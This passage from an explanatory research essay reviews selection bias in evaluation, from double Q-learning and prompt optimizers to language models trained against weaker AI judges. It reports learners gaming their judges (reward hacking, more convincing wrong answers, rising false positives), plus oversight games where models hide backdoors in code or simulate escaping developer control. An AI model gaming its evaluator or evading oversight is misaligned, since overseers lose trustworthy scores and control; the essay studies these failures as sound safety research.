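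The overestimate then enters the target for the previous state, where the program takes another maximum. A state one move from the goal should be worth less than the goal. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and each step adds a bias of 0.067 before discounting, the values keep this order only if γ × 1.067 < 1, so learning should fail when γ is above about 0.94. This worst case assumes the full bias at every step. In experiments with a simulated robot, even the best of six methods failed completely when γ was 0.98 or more. With one of the less successful methods, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

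*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed separating the choice of an action from its valuation. The program keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and trains them on different experiences. When it updates A, it uses A to choose the best next action but takes that action's value from B. Because B's errors are independent of the choice, B's estimate for the chosen action w is right on average, with expected value E[V_w]. This removes the winner's error, but E[V_w] can be below the value of the best action, so the method sometimes underestimates the maximum.

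Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option to walk away. A $1 bet loses about 5 cents on average. After every action had been updated 100,000 times, Q-learning's estimate for every bet was more than $22, or almost $10 with a better learning schedule. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much faster. In a second test, on a small grid, Double Q-learning found much better policies even though its value estimates were about as inaccurate as Q-learning's.

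The separation works less well when the two estimates are related. The version for deep networks uses the current network to choose an action and an older copy of the same network to estimate its value. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) says this only partially reduces the bias.

Q-learning can also correct its overestimates, because acting on one exposes the program to the real reward. Van Hasselt notes that trying overestimated actions more often can reduce the bias. Training against a reward model lacks this correction, since a language model that repeats an overrated answer receives the same inflated score again.

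### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested repeated selection on models that rewrite their own instructions, in experiments where true quality could be measured. The models, mainly with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, sorted questions by the type of answer sought (TREC) and messages from bank customers (Banking77), and solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model saw the current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. Under *greedy acceptance*, the best-scoring new version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions.

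The researchers fixed the design of their main study in advance and ran each setting eight times. The mistakes came from a separate pool of questions, so the size of the selection set affected only the evaluation. In this table, the real gain is the improvement on 600 held-out questions, and the gap is the final selection-set score minus held-out accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Gap, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Gap, 256 questions |
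|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The reduction in the gap was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. Using more questions also produced better instructions on TREC, but did not clearly do so on the other tasks.

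In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every proposed rewrite of the instruction on the held-out questions and found that most were harmful. The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC. Depending on the setting, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, and the average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a 14-billion-parameter model to produce the rewrites made little difference.

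Greedy acceptance kept some harmful versions. In the main study, 19 of the 69 versions accepted with 16 questions and 49 of the 150 accepted with 256 lowered held-out accuracy. The larger set mainly prevented serious mistakes, reducing the share of accepted versions that lowered accuracy by at least 1.8 points (about the margin of error) from 19% to 11%.

When most proposals are harmful, repeated selection can lower quality even with independent Gaussian errors. Suppose that in each round all four new versions are 5 points worse than the current instruction, and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. With fresh questions every round, at least one version looks like an improvement 77% of the time, so accuracy falls by an average of 3.9 points per round even though every accepted change appears to be a gain. The earlier result that such errors cannot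 make the winner worse than a random candidate still holds, but here a random candidate is already worse than the instruction it would replace.

### Lock-in and stricter acceptance rules

Reusing the same questions may limit this decline, because a lucky score on them makes the current instruction harder to replace with a worse one. It also makes it harder to replace with a better one. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but answers 12 of the 16 selection questions correctly, or 75%. A new version with a true accuracy of 69% would get about 11 right, so greedy acceptance would usually reject it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*.

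The data are consistent with lock-in but do not establish it. With 16 questions, the measured gain of versions accepted in the first round was too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that the Gaussian model predicted. For versions that later replaced an already selected instruction, it was too high by 5.2 points, while the model predicted 9.7 for fresh questions. The errors still accumulated. After adjusting for chance error in the starting instruction's score, the gap averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the last ten.

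In a test with 64 questions on TREC, Hu and Tang drew new questions every round. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and its average real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This suggests that lock-in may help when most proposals are harmful, but three runs in one setting are weak evidence.

They also tried three stricter rules in place of greedy acceptance:

- A statistical test, McNemar's test, accepted a version only if its lead was significant at the 5% level. With 16 questions on TREC, it lost 7.4 points of real gain for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one, because it rejected most of the good changes too.
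- A Bayesian rule shrank each measured gain using results from earlier runs. With 16 questions, it ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1.
- "Select-then-confirm" chose a version on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, a difference that was not significant.

On single decisions with 16 fresh questions, the Bayesian rule had beaten greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mostly by accepting fewer changes (8% instead of 44%). Over a whole run, lock-in may already make greedy acceptance cautious, and a stricter rule can also block valuable early changes. Like double Q-learning, select-then-confirm separates choice from valuation, but it reused the same confirming questions every round, so they were independent of the choice only at first.

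### Two published prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in two existing tools that search for better instructions. GEPA rewrites instructions after examining failures. It uses the same validation set throughout the search and returns the instructions that score highest on it. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions first and then searches among them. The next table compares the gain on the validation set with the real gain, in percentage points. The GEPA results are for equal numbers of evaluations.

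| Tool and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Reported gain, 256 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The smaller set distorted GEPA's reported gain but did not reduce its real gain. Each instruction took less evaluation, so GEPA could try many more of them, which may have made up for the noise. MIPROv2 searched almost the same instructions with either set. On TREC, the larger set doubled MIPROv2's real gain but required 16 times as much evaluation. GEPA's published gains were measured on separate test questions, so these results do not call them into question.

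The problem persisted even when a newer Qwen model began from an already competent instruction and used 16 questions. The reported gains from its rewriting loop were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2 points.

### What carries over to a learned evaluator

These experiments use an answer key rather than a learned evaluator, so the noise comes from the limited number of test questions, and adding more questions reduces the error. Hu and Tang could remove the average bias from a loop's reported gain by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. But scoring more answers with the same reward model would not reveal an error that it makes on all of them.

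The arithmetic of a single selection also applies to repeated selection, because the evaluator's error repeats in both cases. The score used for selection is therefore a poor measure of progress, and the error can accumulate over rounds.

Other findings depend on the keep-or-reject loop. Reinforcement learning draws its candidates from the current policy, so before selection they are on average as good as that policy. In the ideal case, then, it has no direct counterpart to the steady decline that harmful proposals cause in the loop. Lock-in may not carry over either, because it requires each new candidate to beat the lucky score of a single current version.

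## Why might the curse be worse when a weak supervisor judges a strong learner?

Developers mostly use learned evaluators when no answer key exists. As language models improve, the evaluator may be less skilled than the model it scores. For example, a person may be unable to follow a model's long proof, or a laboratory may use last year's model to judge this year's. Here the evaluator is the *supervisor*, the model it scores is the *learner*, and the difference in skill between them is the *capability gap*.

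The harm from a weak supervisor's errors depends on how the developer uses its scores. Suppose a supervisor scores 100 equally good answers, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If a learner averages all 100 scores to estimate how good such answers are, most of the error cancels, and the estimate is typically off by about 0.1. If the developer instead keeps the answer with the highest score, that answer's error averages 2.5, because the highest score goes to the answer the supervisor overrated most.

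As with repeated scoring, averaging does not remove systematic errors. If the supervisor overrates every answer that cites a source, a learner trained on 100 of its scores will learn to overrate those answers too.

### Learning from a fixed set of weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what a strong model learns from a weak model's labels on a fixed dataset. The experiment had three steps:

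1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then used it to label new examples.
2. They trained a larger model, the learner, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best accuracy it could reach.

They measure success by the *performance gap recovered*, (learner − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor), where each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor scores 60%, the learner 70% and the ceiling 80%, the learner has recovered half of the gap.

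The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Learners almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language classification datasets, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest learners often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, recovery could exceed 40% when the gap was small, but it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors. Learners did worst when trained as reward models on people's preferences between ChatGPT answers, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

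Averaging explains only part of these gains, because the supervisor's errors depended on the example and were not simple random noise. Burns and colleagues suggest that the learner acquired much of the knowledge the task requires during pretraining, and the labels only need to bring it out.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" raises the concern that a strong learner will copy its weak supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, a learner that fitted the supervisor's labels perfectly would be no more accurate than the supervisor. The paper reports signs of copying, as learners often agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. On the preference task, when the gap between supervisor and learner was large, the learner's accuracy often rose and then fell within one pass through the data.

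But larger learners copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. On the language tasks, when the gap between supervisor and learner was largest, adding a training term that rewarded the learner for its own confident predictions raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues caution that copying may be a bigger problem with human supervisors, because future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people judge.

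Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but did not train anything against them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a learner against a weaker judge on difficult mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The judge could solve 67% of the validation problems itself. The learner reached 73%, compared with 77% for a learner rewarded for correct answers, which is a recovery of 56% by Burns and colleagues' measure. With further training, the judge's scores kept rising while the learner's accuracy fell.

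### Two ways for reliability to fall

When a supervisor cannot follow an answer, its errors may grow because it has to guess whether a step is valid. Its scores may also stop reflecting real differences in quality, much as two proofs look equally good to someone who understands neither. Both problems lower the supervisor's reliability, which is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from true quality.

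Take a supervisor with a reliability of 0.8, where true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Its reliability drops to 0.2 if the error's standard deviation rises to 2. It also drops to 0.2 if the error stays the same but the supervisor can see only a part of quality with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the hidden part is independent of the score, selection leaves it at its average, so only the visible part counts in the formulas. For the best of 100 answers, the Gaussian model gives:

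| Supervisor | Reliability | Winner's lead in score | Quality gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can follow the answers | 0.8 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| Makes larger errors | 0.2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| Sees smaller differences in quality | 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.28 | 1.12 |

Error makes up 80% of the winner's lead in both of the lower rows. Larger errors halve the quality gain and multiply the inflation by eight, while smaller visible differences cut the quality gain to one-eighth and double the inflation. Smaller visible differences also halve the winner's lead in score, so a developer might conclude that the learner's answers are all about equally good.

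Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that language models judge solutions to hard problems poorly. They had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems with known answers. On mathematics problems that the models solved only 10% to 30% of the time, the judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65% as they became more capable, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to work out their own answer and compare the solution with it. When they rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, their own answer contained a mistake 39% of the time.

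These results show the effect of harder problems, not of a stronger learner on the same problems. Neither kind of failure alone would cause overoptimization in the Gaussian model.

### More convincing mistakes

A stronger learner's wrong answers may be harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues tested this on problems where every model gave at least one wrong solution. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 32% of wrong mathematics solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but 83% of those from a newer 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Almost all the judges showed the same trend. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

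*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) reports a different result from a test in which models had to hide a backdoor in a program, meaning a flaw that produces wrong output on a chosen input. Stronger models produced a working backdoor more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker models. Skill at a task may therefore make honest mistakes more convincing without making a model better at hiding a deliberate flaw.

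Training against a judge can make mistakes more convincing even without a capability gap. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes models trained by self-play on school mathematics problems, with a language model's verdict as the reward. After one round, the original judge's false positive rate on the 8-billion-parameter model's answers rose from 44% to 93%, although the number of wrong answers barely changed. The false positive rate did not rise in a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead.

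### Mistakes that the supervisor shares

A supervisor cannot correct a mistake it would make itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that an AI evaluator passes its blind spots on to the learner, and that repeatedly training both can stabilize those blind spots instead of removing them.

A larger gap in ability between the supervisor and the learner could make the curse worse. Suppose problems differ only in difficulty, and each model solves every problem up to its own level. A learner stronger than the supervisor would then fail only on problems that the supervisor can't solve either. The supervisor could catch some of a weaker learner's mistakes, because that learner would also fail on problems the supervisor can solve.

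Real skills don't follow such a simple pattern, and a supervisor may reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. The harm is greatest when both models make the same mistake, perhaps because they learned it from the same web pages. Zhou and colleagues cite another group's finding that judges from a different model family work particularly well, which makes sense if models in one family tend to share mistakes.

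### A stronger learner is right more often

As a learner becomes more skilled, its wrong answers become more convincing but also rarer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used two small Qwen learners, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, that solved 33% and 61% of school mathematics problems. Suppose a supervisor accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones from either learner. By the same arithmetic as for the programming tests, 66% of the weaker learner's accepted answers are correct, and 86% of the stronger one's. The inflation also falls. If we count acceptance as a score of 1 and rejection as 0, the average error among accepted answers exceeds the average among all answers by 0.27 for the weaker learner and 0.18 for the stronger one.

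The supervisor might accept more of the stronger learner's mistakes. Wang measured this before any training against the judges, setting each judge's threshold to accept 80% of each learner's correct answers. The last two columns combine these measurements with the 33% and 61% above. They are approximate because Wang measured acceptance on more varied samples than those used for accuracy.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, weaker learner | Wrong answers accepted, stronger learner | Accepted answers that are correct, weaker learner | Accepted answers that are correct, stronger learner |
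|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 45% | 56% | 47% | 69% |
| Llama 3B | 45% | 54% | 47% | 70% |
| Qwen 3B | 27% | 36% | 60% | 78% |
| Qwen 7B | 16% | 22% | 71% | 85% |

All four judges accepted more of the stronger learner's mistakes, but its accepted answers were still more likely to be correct. But none of these judges is smaller than the learner it judged, so the table does not show what happens when the supervisor is much weaker.

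More convincing mistakes can cancel the benefit of a stronger learner's greater accuracy. If the supervisor accepts correct answers at the same rate, this happens only when its false positive rate rises by at least the same factor as the learner's odds of being right. Going from 33% to 61% accuracy multiplies those odds by 3.2, so a false positive rate of 20% would have to rise to about 64%. Zhou and colleagues measured a rise from 32% to 83%, a factor of 2.6, which is enough to cancel an improvement in the learner from 33% to 56%.

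In one comparison by Zhou and colleagues, a larger model's greater accuracy slightly outweighed its smaller gain from filtering. They used GPT-4o to filter solutions to fairly easy mathematics problems from two Gemma models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The larger model's lead shrank from 10.3 points before filtering to 2.5 points after it.

This arithmetic holds for best-of-n, where the learner does not change. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, assumes that the learner's errors do not depend on the evaluator when it derives the gains from filtering. It notes that optimizing a learner for acceptance breaks this assumption. At the 93% false positive rate found after self-play, even a judge that accepted every correct answer could raise a learner's accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

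### Oversight as a contest between two skills

Engels and colleagues model oversight as a game in which one model tries to get past another. Each model has two Elo ratings, as in chess, one for catching and one for evading. If the supervisor's catching rating is G and the learner's evading rating is H, the supervisor wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A learner with a 400-point advantage therefore wins ten games for every one it loses.

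Each of these ratings depends on the model's general skill, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. In their model, a rating is flat until general skill reaches the minimum the game requires, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again when extra skill no longer helps. Let g be the supervisor's general skill, g + Δ the learner's, and s and t the slopes for catching and evading. In the sloping range,

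H − G = constant + (t − s)g + tΔ.

The capability gap Δ determines the result by itself only if the two slopes are equal. Otherwise, the same gap can be harmless between two weak models and serious between two strong ones, or the reverse. The effect of the gap also depends on t. If the two sides would be evenly matched with no gap, then at a gap of 400 points the supervisor wins 9% of games when t is 1, 36% when t is 0.25, and 50% when t is 0. In the last case, the result depends only on the supervisor's skill, so making the learner stronger has no effect.

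The slopes varied across the four games that Engels and colleagues tested. In debates, where a judge chose between two opposing arguments, stronger judges did better but stronger debaters did not. When the task was writing backdoors, general skill helped the attacker much more than the supervisor. The other two games were Mafia, a party game with a hidden killer, and a simulation in which an AI system tries to escape its developer's control. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with backdoors and 9.4% in the escape simulation. These estimates allow a chain of intermediate supervisors, each overseeing the next, and assume the best chain length. The debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

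These numbers are limited evidence about the optimizer's curse. Each model has a single rating per role that applies against every opponent, so the ratings cannot represent blind spots shared by a particular supervisor and learner. The researchers also instructed the models to evade oversight rather than training them to, and they say that reinforcement learning from human feedback still needs testing. The games also leave out selection among many candidates. A supervisor that catches 90% of attempts will catch all of ten independent ones only 35% of the time, so a success rate for single games can greatly overstate safety when a developer draws many candidates.

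### A supervisor that covers only part of quality

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that quality has more aspects than any evaluator can score. A learner divides limited effort among these aspects, weighting each one partly by its true importance and partly by its weight in the score, which is zero for aspects the evaluator does not cover. Wang and Huang prove that the learner never puts more than the ideal effort into the uncovered aspects and always produces lower total quality than it could. Economists have long known a similar result about employees whose pay depends on only part of their work.

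For example, suppose quality has 100 equally important aspects, and quality in each grows with the square root of effort. The evaluator covers 50 of them at their true weights, and the learner gives equal weight to the score and to true importance. Each uncovered aspect then gets a quarter of the effort of a covered one, and total quality is 5% below its maximum. If the learner becomes more capable and has twice as much effort to spend, but coverage stays the same, its work improves by 41% in every aspect and total quality is still 5% below the new maximum.

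Wang and Huang get a gap effect by adding the assumption that the evaluator's effective coverage does not rise as the learner becomes more capable. Their reason is that more capable learners produce more complex outputs, which take more information to evaluate. They conjecture that above some level of capability, a learner would put part of its effort into making its outputs hard to evaluate, and that making it more capable could then lower the outputs' true quality. They give a partial argument for this but no proof or experiment.

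Narrower coverage makes the loss larger if the score's total weight stays at 100 and is concentrated on the aspects the evaluator still covers. In the example, the loss is then 11% with 50 aspects covered and 80% with one. Narrower coverage alone does not increase the loss. If the evaluator covered only one aspect, at its true weight, the loss would fall from 5% to 0.5%, because the score would distort the effort on only one aspect in 100. Developers who train equally hard against a narrower score may be closer to the first case, but that is an additional assumption.

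The evidence on the coverage assumption is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected fewer of the wrong solutions from stronger models, which supports the assumption, but also recognized slightly more of the correct ones. A capable learner can also help its supervisor. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could consult an unreliable language model did substantially better on difficult questions than they or the model did alone, though that model had not been trained to win their approval.

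Kenton and colleagues tested such help under training pressure by training the same model both to solve problems and to criticize the solutions. The weaker judge read the criticism before deciding. Its verdicts tracked the correct answers for much longer during training than without a critic. In early runs with no word limit, though, the critic's responses grew much longer, and the critic soon led the judge to reject nearly every solution.

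## Do experiments show that the capability gap matters, or only the quality of the judge?

Suppose a judge works acceptably with this year's learner, and the developer wants to know whether it will still work with next year's stronger one. If the capability gap itself matters, the stronger learner will get more wrong answers past the same judge, and every new learner will need a better judge. If only the judge's quality matters, the same judge should work about as well as before.

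Wang calls these the *gap account* and the *judge account*. Let j be the judge's skill and ℓ the learner's, and suppose the damage from training is a constant plus βℓ − αj. Under the gap account, α and β are equal and positive, so only the difference ℓ − j counts. Under the judge account, β is zero. (In Engels and colleagues' model of oversight games, α and β correspond to the slopes for catching and evading.) The accounts make these predictions:

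| What the experiment changes | Gap account | Judge account |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge, same learner | More damage | More damage |
| Stronger learner, same judge | More damage | No change |
| Learner and judge both stronger by the same amount | No change | Less damage |

An intermediate account is also possible, with β positive but smaller than α. An experiment that only weakens the judge cannot distinguish between the accounts.

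### Twelve pairings on school mathematics

Wang's preprint of October 2026 varies both the learner and the judge. Wang used reinforcement learning to train the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen learners from the previous section on school mathematics problems, with rewards from eight judges in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Four judges were used with both learners and four with only one, which gives 12 pairings with two to four runs each. The judges did not change during training. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked if the final answer was correct.

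Let F₀ be the judge's false positive rate before training, at the threshold where it accepts 80% of the learner's correct answers, and F its rate at the same threshold later in training. The *fooled fraction* is

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

The value of h starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. A rise in the false positive rate from 27% to 86% gives an h of about 0.8. The *onset* measures how fast training exploits the judge, and is the first training step at which h reaches a set level (0.5 or 0.3) for two consecutive five-step windows. The *plateau* is the average h over steps 101 to 150, which measures how far the exploitation goes.

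The table gives the onset for h = 0.3, because some runs never reached 0.5. AUC is the judge's value before training.

| Judge | Learner | AUC | Onset (steps) | Plateau | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
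| Qwen 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 | 61% → 47% |

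The judges' acceptance of held-out answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang logged it. With the Qwen 3B judge, for example, it rose from 57% to 91% for the smaller learner. Accuracy did not rise with acceptance. The largest average gain at any checkpoint in any pairing was 3.7 points, about one standard error. Single runs gained up to 8.5 points, so small real improvements are possible.

To check whether the training recipe could improve these learners at all, Wang repeated it with correct answers as the reward. The larger learner's held-out accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were responsible for its earlier lack of progress. The smaller learner gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so the recipe may have been too weak for it.

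Accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, which a developer could easily mistake for learning. Wang checked four of these pairings and found that the learner's random samples had mostly become more like its most likely answer. The accuracy of the most likely answers had hardly changed.

### What predicted the damage

Judges with a higher AUC had lower plateaus. The rank correlation over the 12 pairings was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. To test whether the capability gap matters, Wang measured the judge's lead over the learner as logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). This lead's correlation with the plateau was only −0.30, and the interval included zero.

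Two comparisons planned in advance set a larger lead against a better judge:

- The smaller learner with the Qwen 3B judge (a lead of 2.40) against the larger learner with the Qwen 7B judge (1.49). Under the gap account, the first pairing should hold out at least as long. Instead, it reached h = 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner, and its plateau was 0.40 higher.
- The smaller learner with the Qwen 1.5B judge (1.76) against the larger learner with the Qwen 3B judge (0.99). The first pairing reached h = 0.5 about 1.9 times sooner, and its plateau was 0.32 higher.

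Both results count against a pure gap account, in which α and β are equal. They don't show that β is zero, because the judge differs as well as the learner.

The rows that share a judge bear on β more directly. Replacing the smaller learner with the larger one cuts the judge's lead by 1.3 to 1.5. Replacing the Qwen 7B judge with the Qwen 1.5B judge cuts it by only 1.0 to 1.2, yet raises the plateau by 0.60 for the smaller learner and 0.55 for the larger one. If only the lead mattered, the change of learner should have done at least as much damage. It changed the plateau by between −0.16 and +0.04. (The Qwen 1.5B judge had almost no room for a higher plateau, but the other three did.)

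Wang's tests of learner size had mixed results. With the Qwen 7B judge, the larger learner reached h = 0.5 in about half as many steps as the smaller one, as expected if the capability gap matters. But three of the four runs with the smaller learner never reached h = 0.5, so the step count for that learner is extrapolated, and the learners did not differ at h = 0.3. With the Qwen 3B judge, the larger learner took longer to reach h = 0.3.

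Only one judge, Qwen3 0.6B, was smaller than the learner it trained, which had 1.5B parameters. With this judge, onset came at 18 steps and the plateau was 0.98, compared with 17 steps and 0.97 when the Qwen 1.5B judge trained the same learner. These results show no sign of a gap effect, but the test is weak. The small judge was nearly as skilled as the learner, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems to the learner's 61%. The comparison plateau was also already at 0.97, which left little room for a worse judge to show more damage.

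AUC does not capture everything about a judge either. Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3B had almost the same AUC on the larger learner's answers, but the onset was 18 steps for one and 34 for the other. Wang also tried to predict the plateaus of three new judges from measurements made before training. Ranking them by AUC gave the right order and the predictor chosen in advance did not, but random guessing would do so one time in six.

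Wang cautions that, with only 12 pairings, the correlations for AUC and for the lead are too uncertain to distinguish statistically. The difference between them is −0.38 for the plateau, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. The study covers one task, one training recipe, learners of up to 1.5 billion parameters and judges that answer without reasoning first. It is a single-author preprint, and a language model ran the computations and drafted the text under Wang's direction.

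### Changing only the judge

Kenton and colleagues argue that the capability gap matters, writing that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Their models were far more capable than Wang's. The learner was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the learner's reward was the share that were favourable.

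Training against this judge first raised and then lowered the learner's accuracy. During that training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With the same learner, its verdicts stopped tracking the correct answers much sooner. This is good evidence that a worse judge does more harm, but we would expect that result whether the capability gap matters or only the judge's quality does. No experiment in the paper keeps the judge fixed while varying the learner's strength, so the design doesn't support the word "precisely".

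The course of a single run doesn't favor the gap account. The learner started slightly below the judge in accuracy, soon overtook it, and only later began to decline. By the time it declined, it had also trained for longer against the judge's errors, which would cause a decline under either account.

Other experiments keep both models the same, which fixes the capability gap, and change only how the judge works. The results still vary, sometimes by a large amount. When the judge also read a critic's objections, Kenton and colleagues' learner peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 72% of a trained learner's wrong answers when instructed to recompute the solution before scoring, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the learner's.

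The wording of a judge's instructions can determine whether a model learns to exploit the judge's errors. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judge its own solutions to number puzzles under four versions of the instructions. With three versions, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors and its true performance suffered. With the fourth and most explicit version, the model improved by about 20%, as much as it did with a program that checked the arithmetic exactly.

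A judge's size or benchmark score is therefore a poor summary of its quality as an evaluator. So is its accuracy on a fixed test, according to Raychev and colleagues, who trained story-writing models against Qwen judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges produced substantially better learners, and increasing the judge's size still helped when it was already larger than the learner. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that answered directly, but they produced a worse learner in seven of eight matched settings.

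### Changing the learner and the judge together

When a model judges its own answers, using a larger model makes the learner stronger but also changes the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* used this setup in a self-play experiment that trained each Qwen model to prefer the answers it had accepted. A required answer format suppressed the models' reasoning, which kept accuracy low. On 1,319 test problems, the share of its own answers that the 4-billion-parameter model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

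The paper repeats the experiment with models of four sizes on a smaller set of problems. After training, acceptance exceeded accuracy by 64 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 61 at 4 billion, 62 at 8 billion and 53 at 14 billion. These results do not establish whether the largest model was a somewhat better judge or whether damage hardly depends on size because the capability gap is always zero. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model accepted 61% of wrong answers and the 8-billion one 44%, so the larger model did not start as the stricter judge.

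The difference between acceptance and accuracy also depends directly on the learner. If a is the learner's accuracy, T the share of correct answers the judge accepts and F its false positive rate, the average evaluator error is

E[X] = (1 − a)F − a(1 − T),

which can never exceed 1 − a, the learner's share of wrong answers. After training, the false positive rate was close to 90% at all three of the larger sizes, so the smaller difference at 14 billion parameters mostly reflects better mathematics. When the 4-billion-parameter model could reason at length, its starting accuracy was 84% and the difference after training was only 9 points, although it still accepted 54% of its wrong answers.

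Simonds and colleagues provide the clearest case of a judge improving a learner that was better at the task. GPT-4o solved 42% of the problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, while the learner, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, started at 50%. After training with GPT-4o as the judge, the learner solved 67% and was still improving when the researchers stopped training because of the cost.

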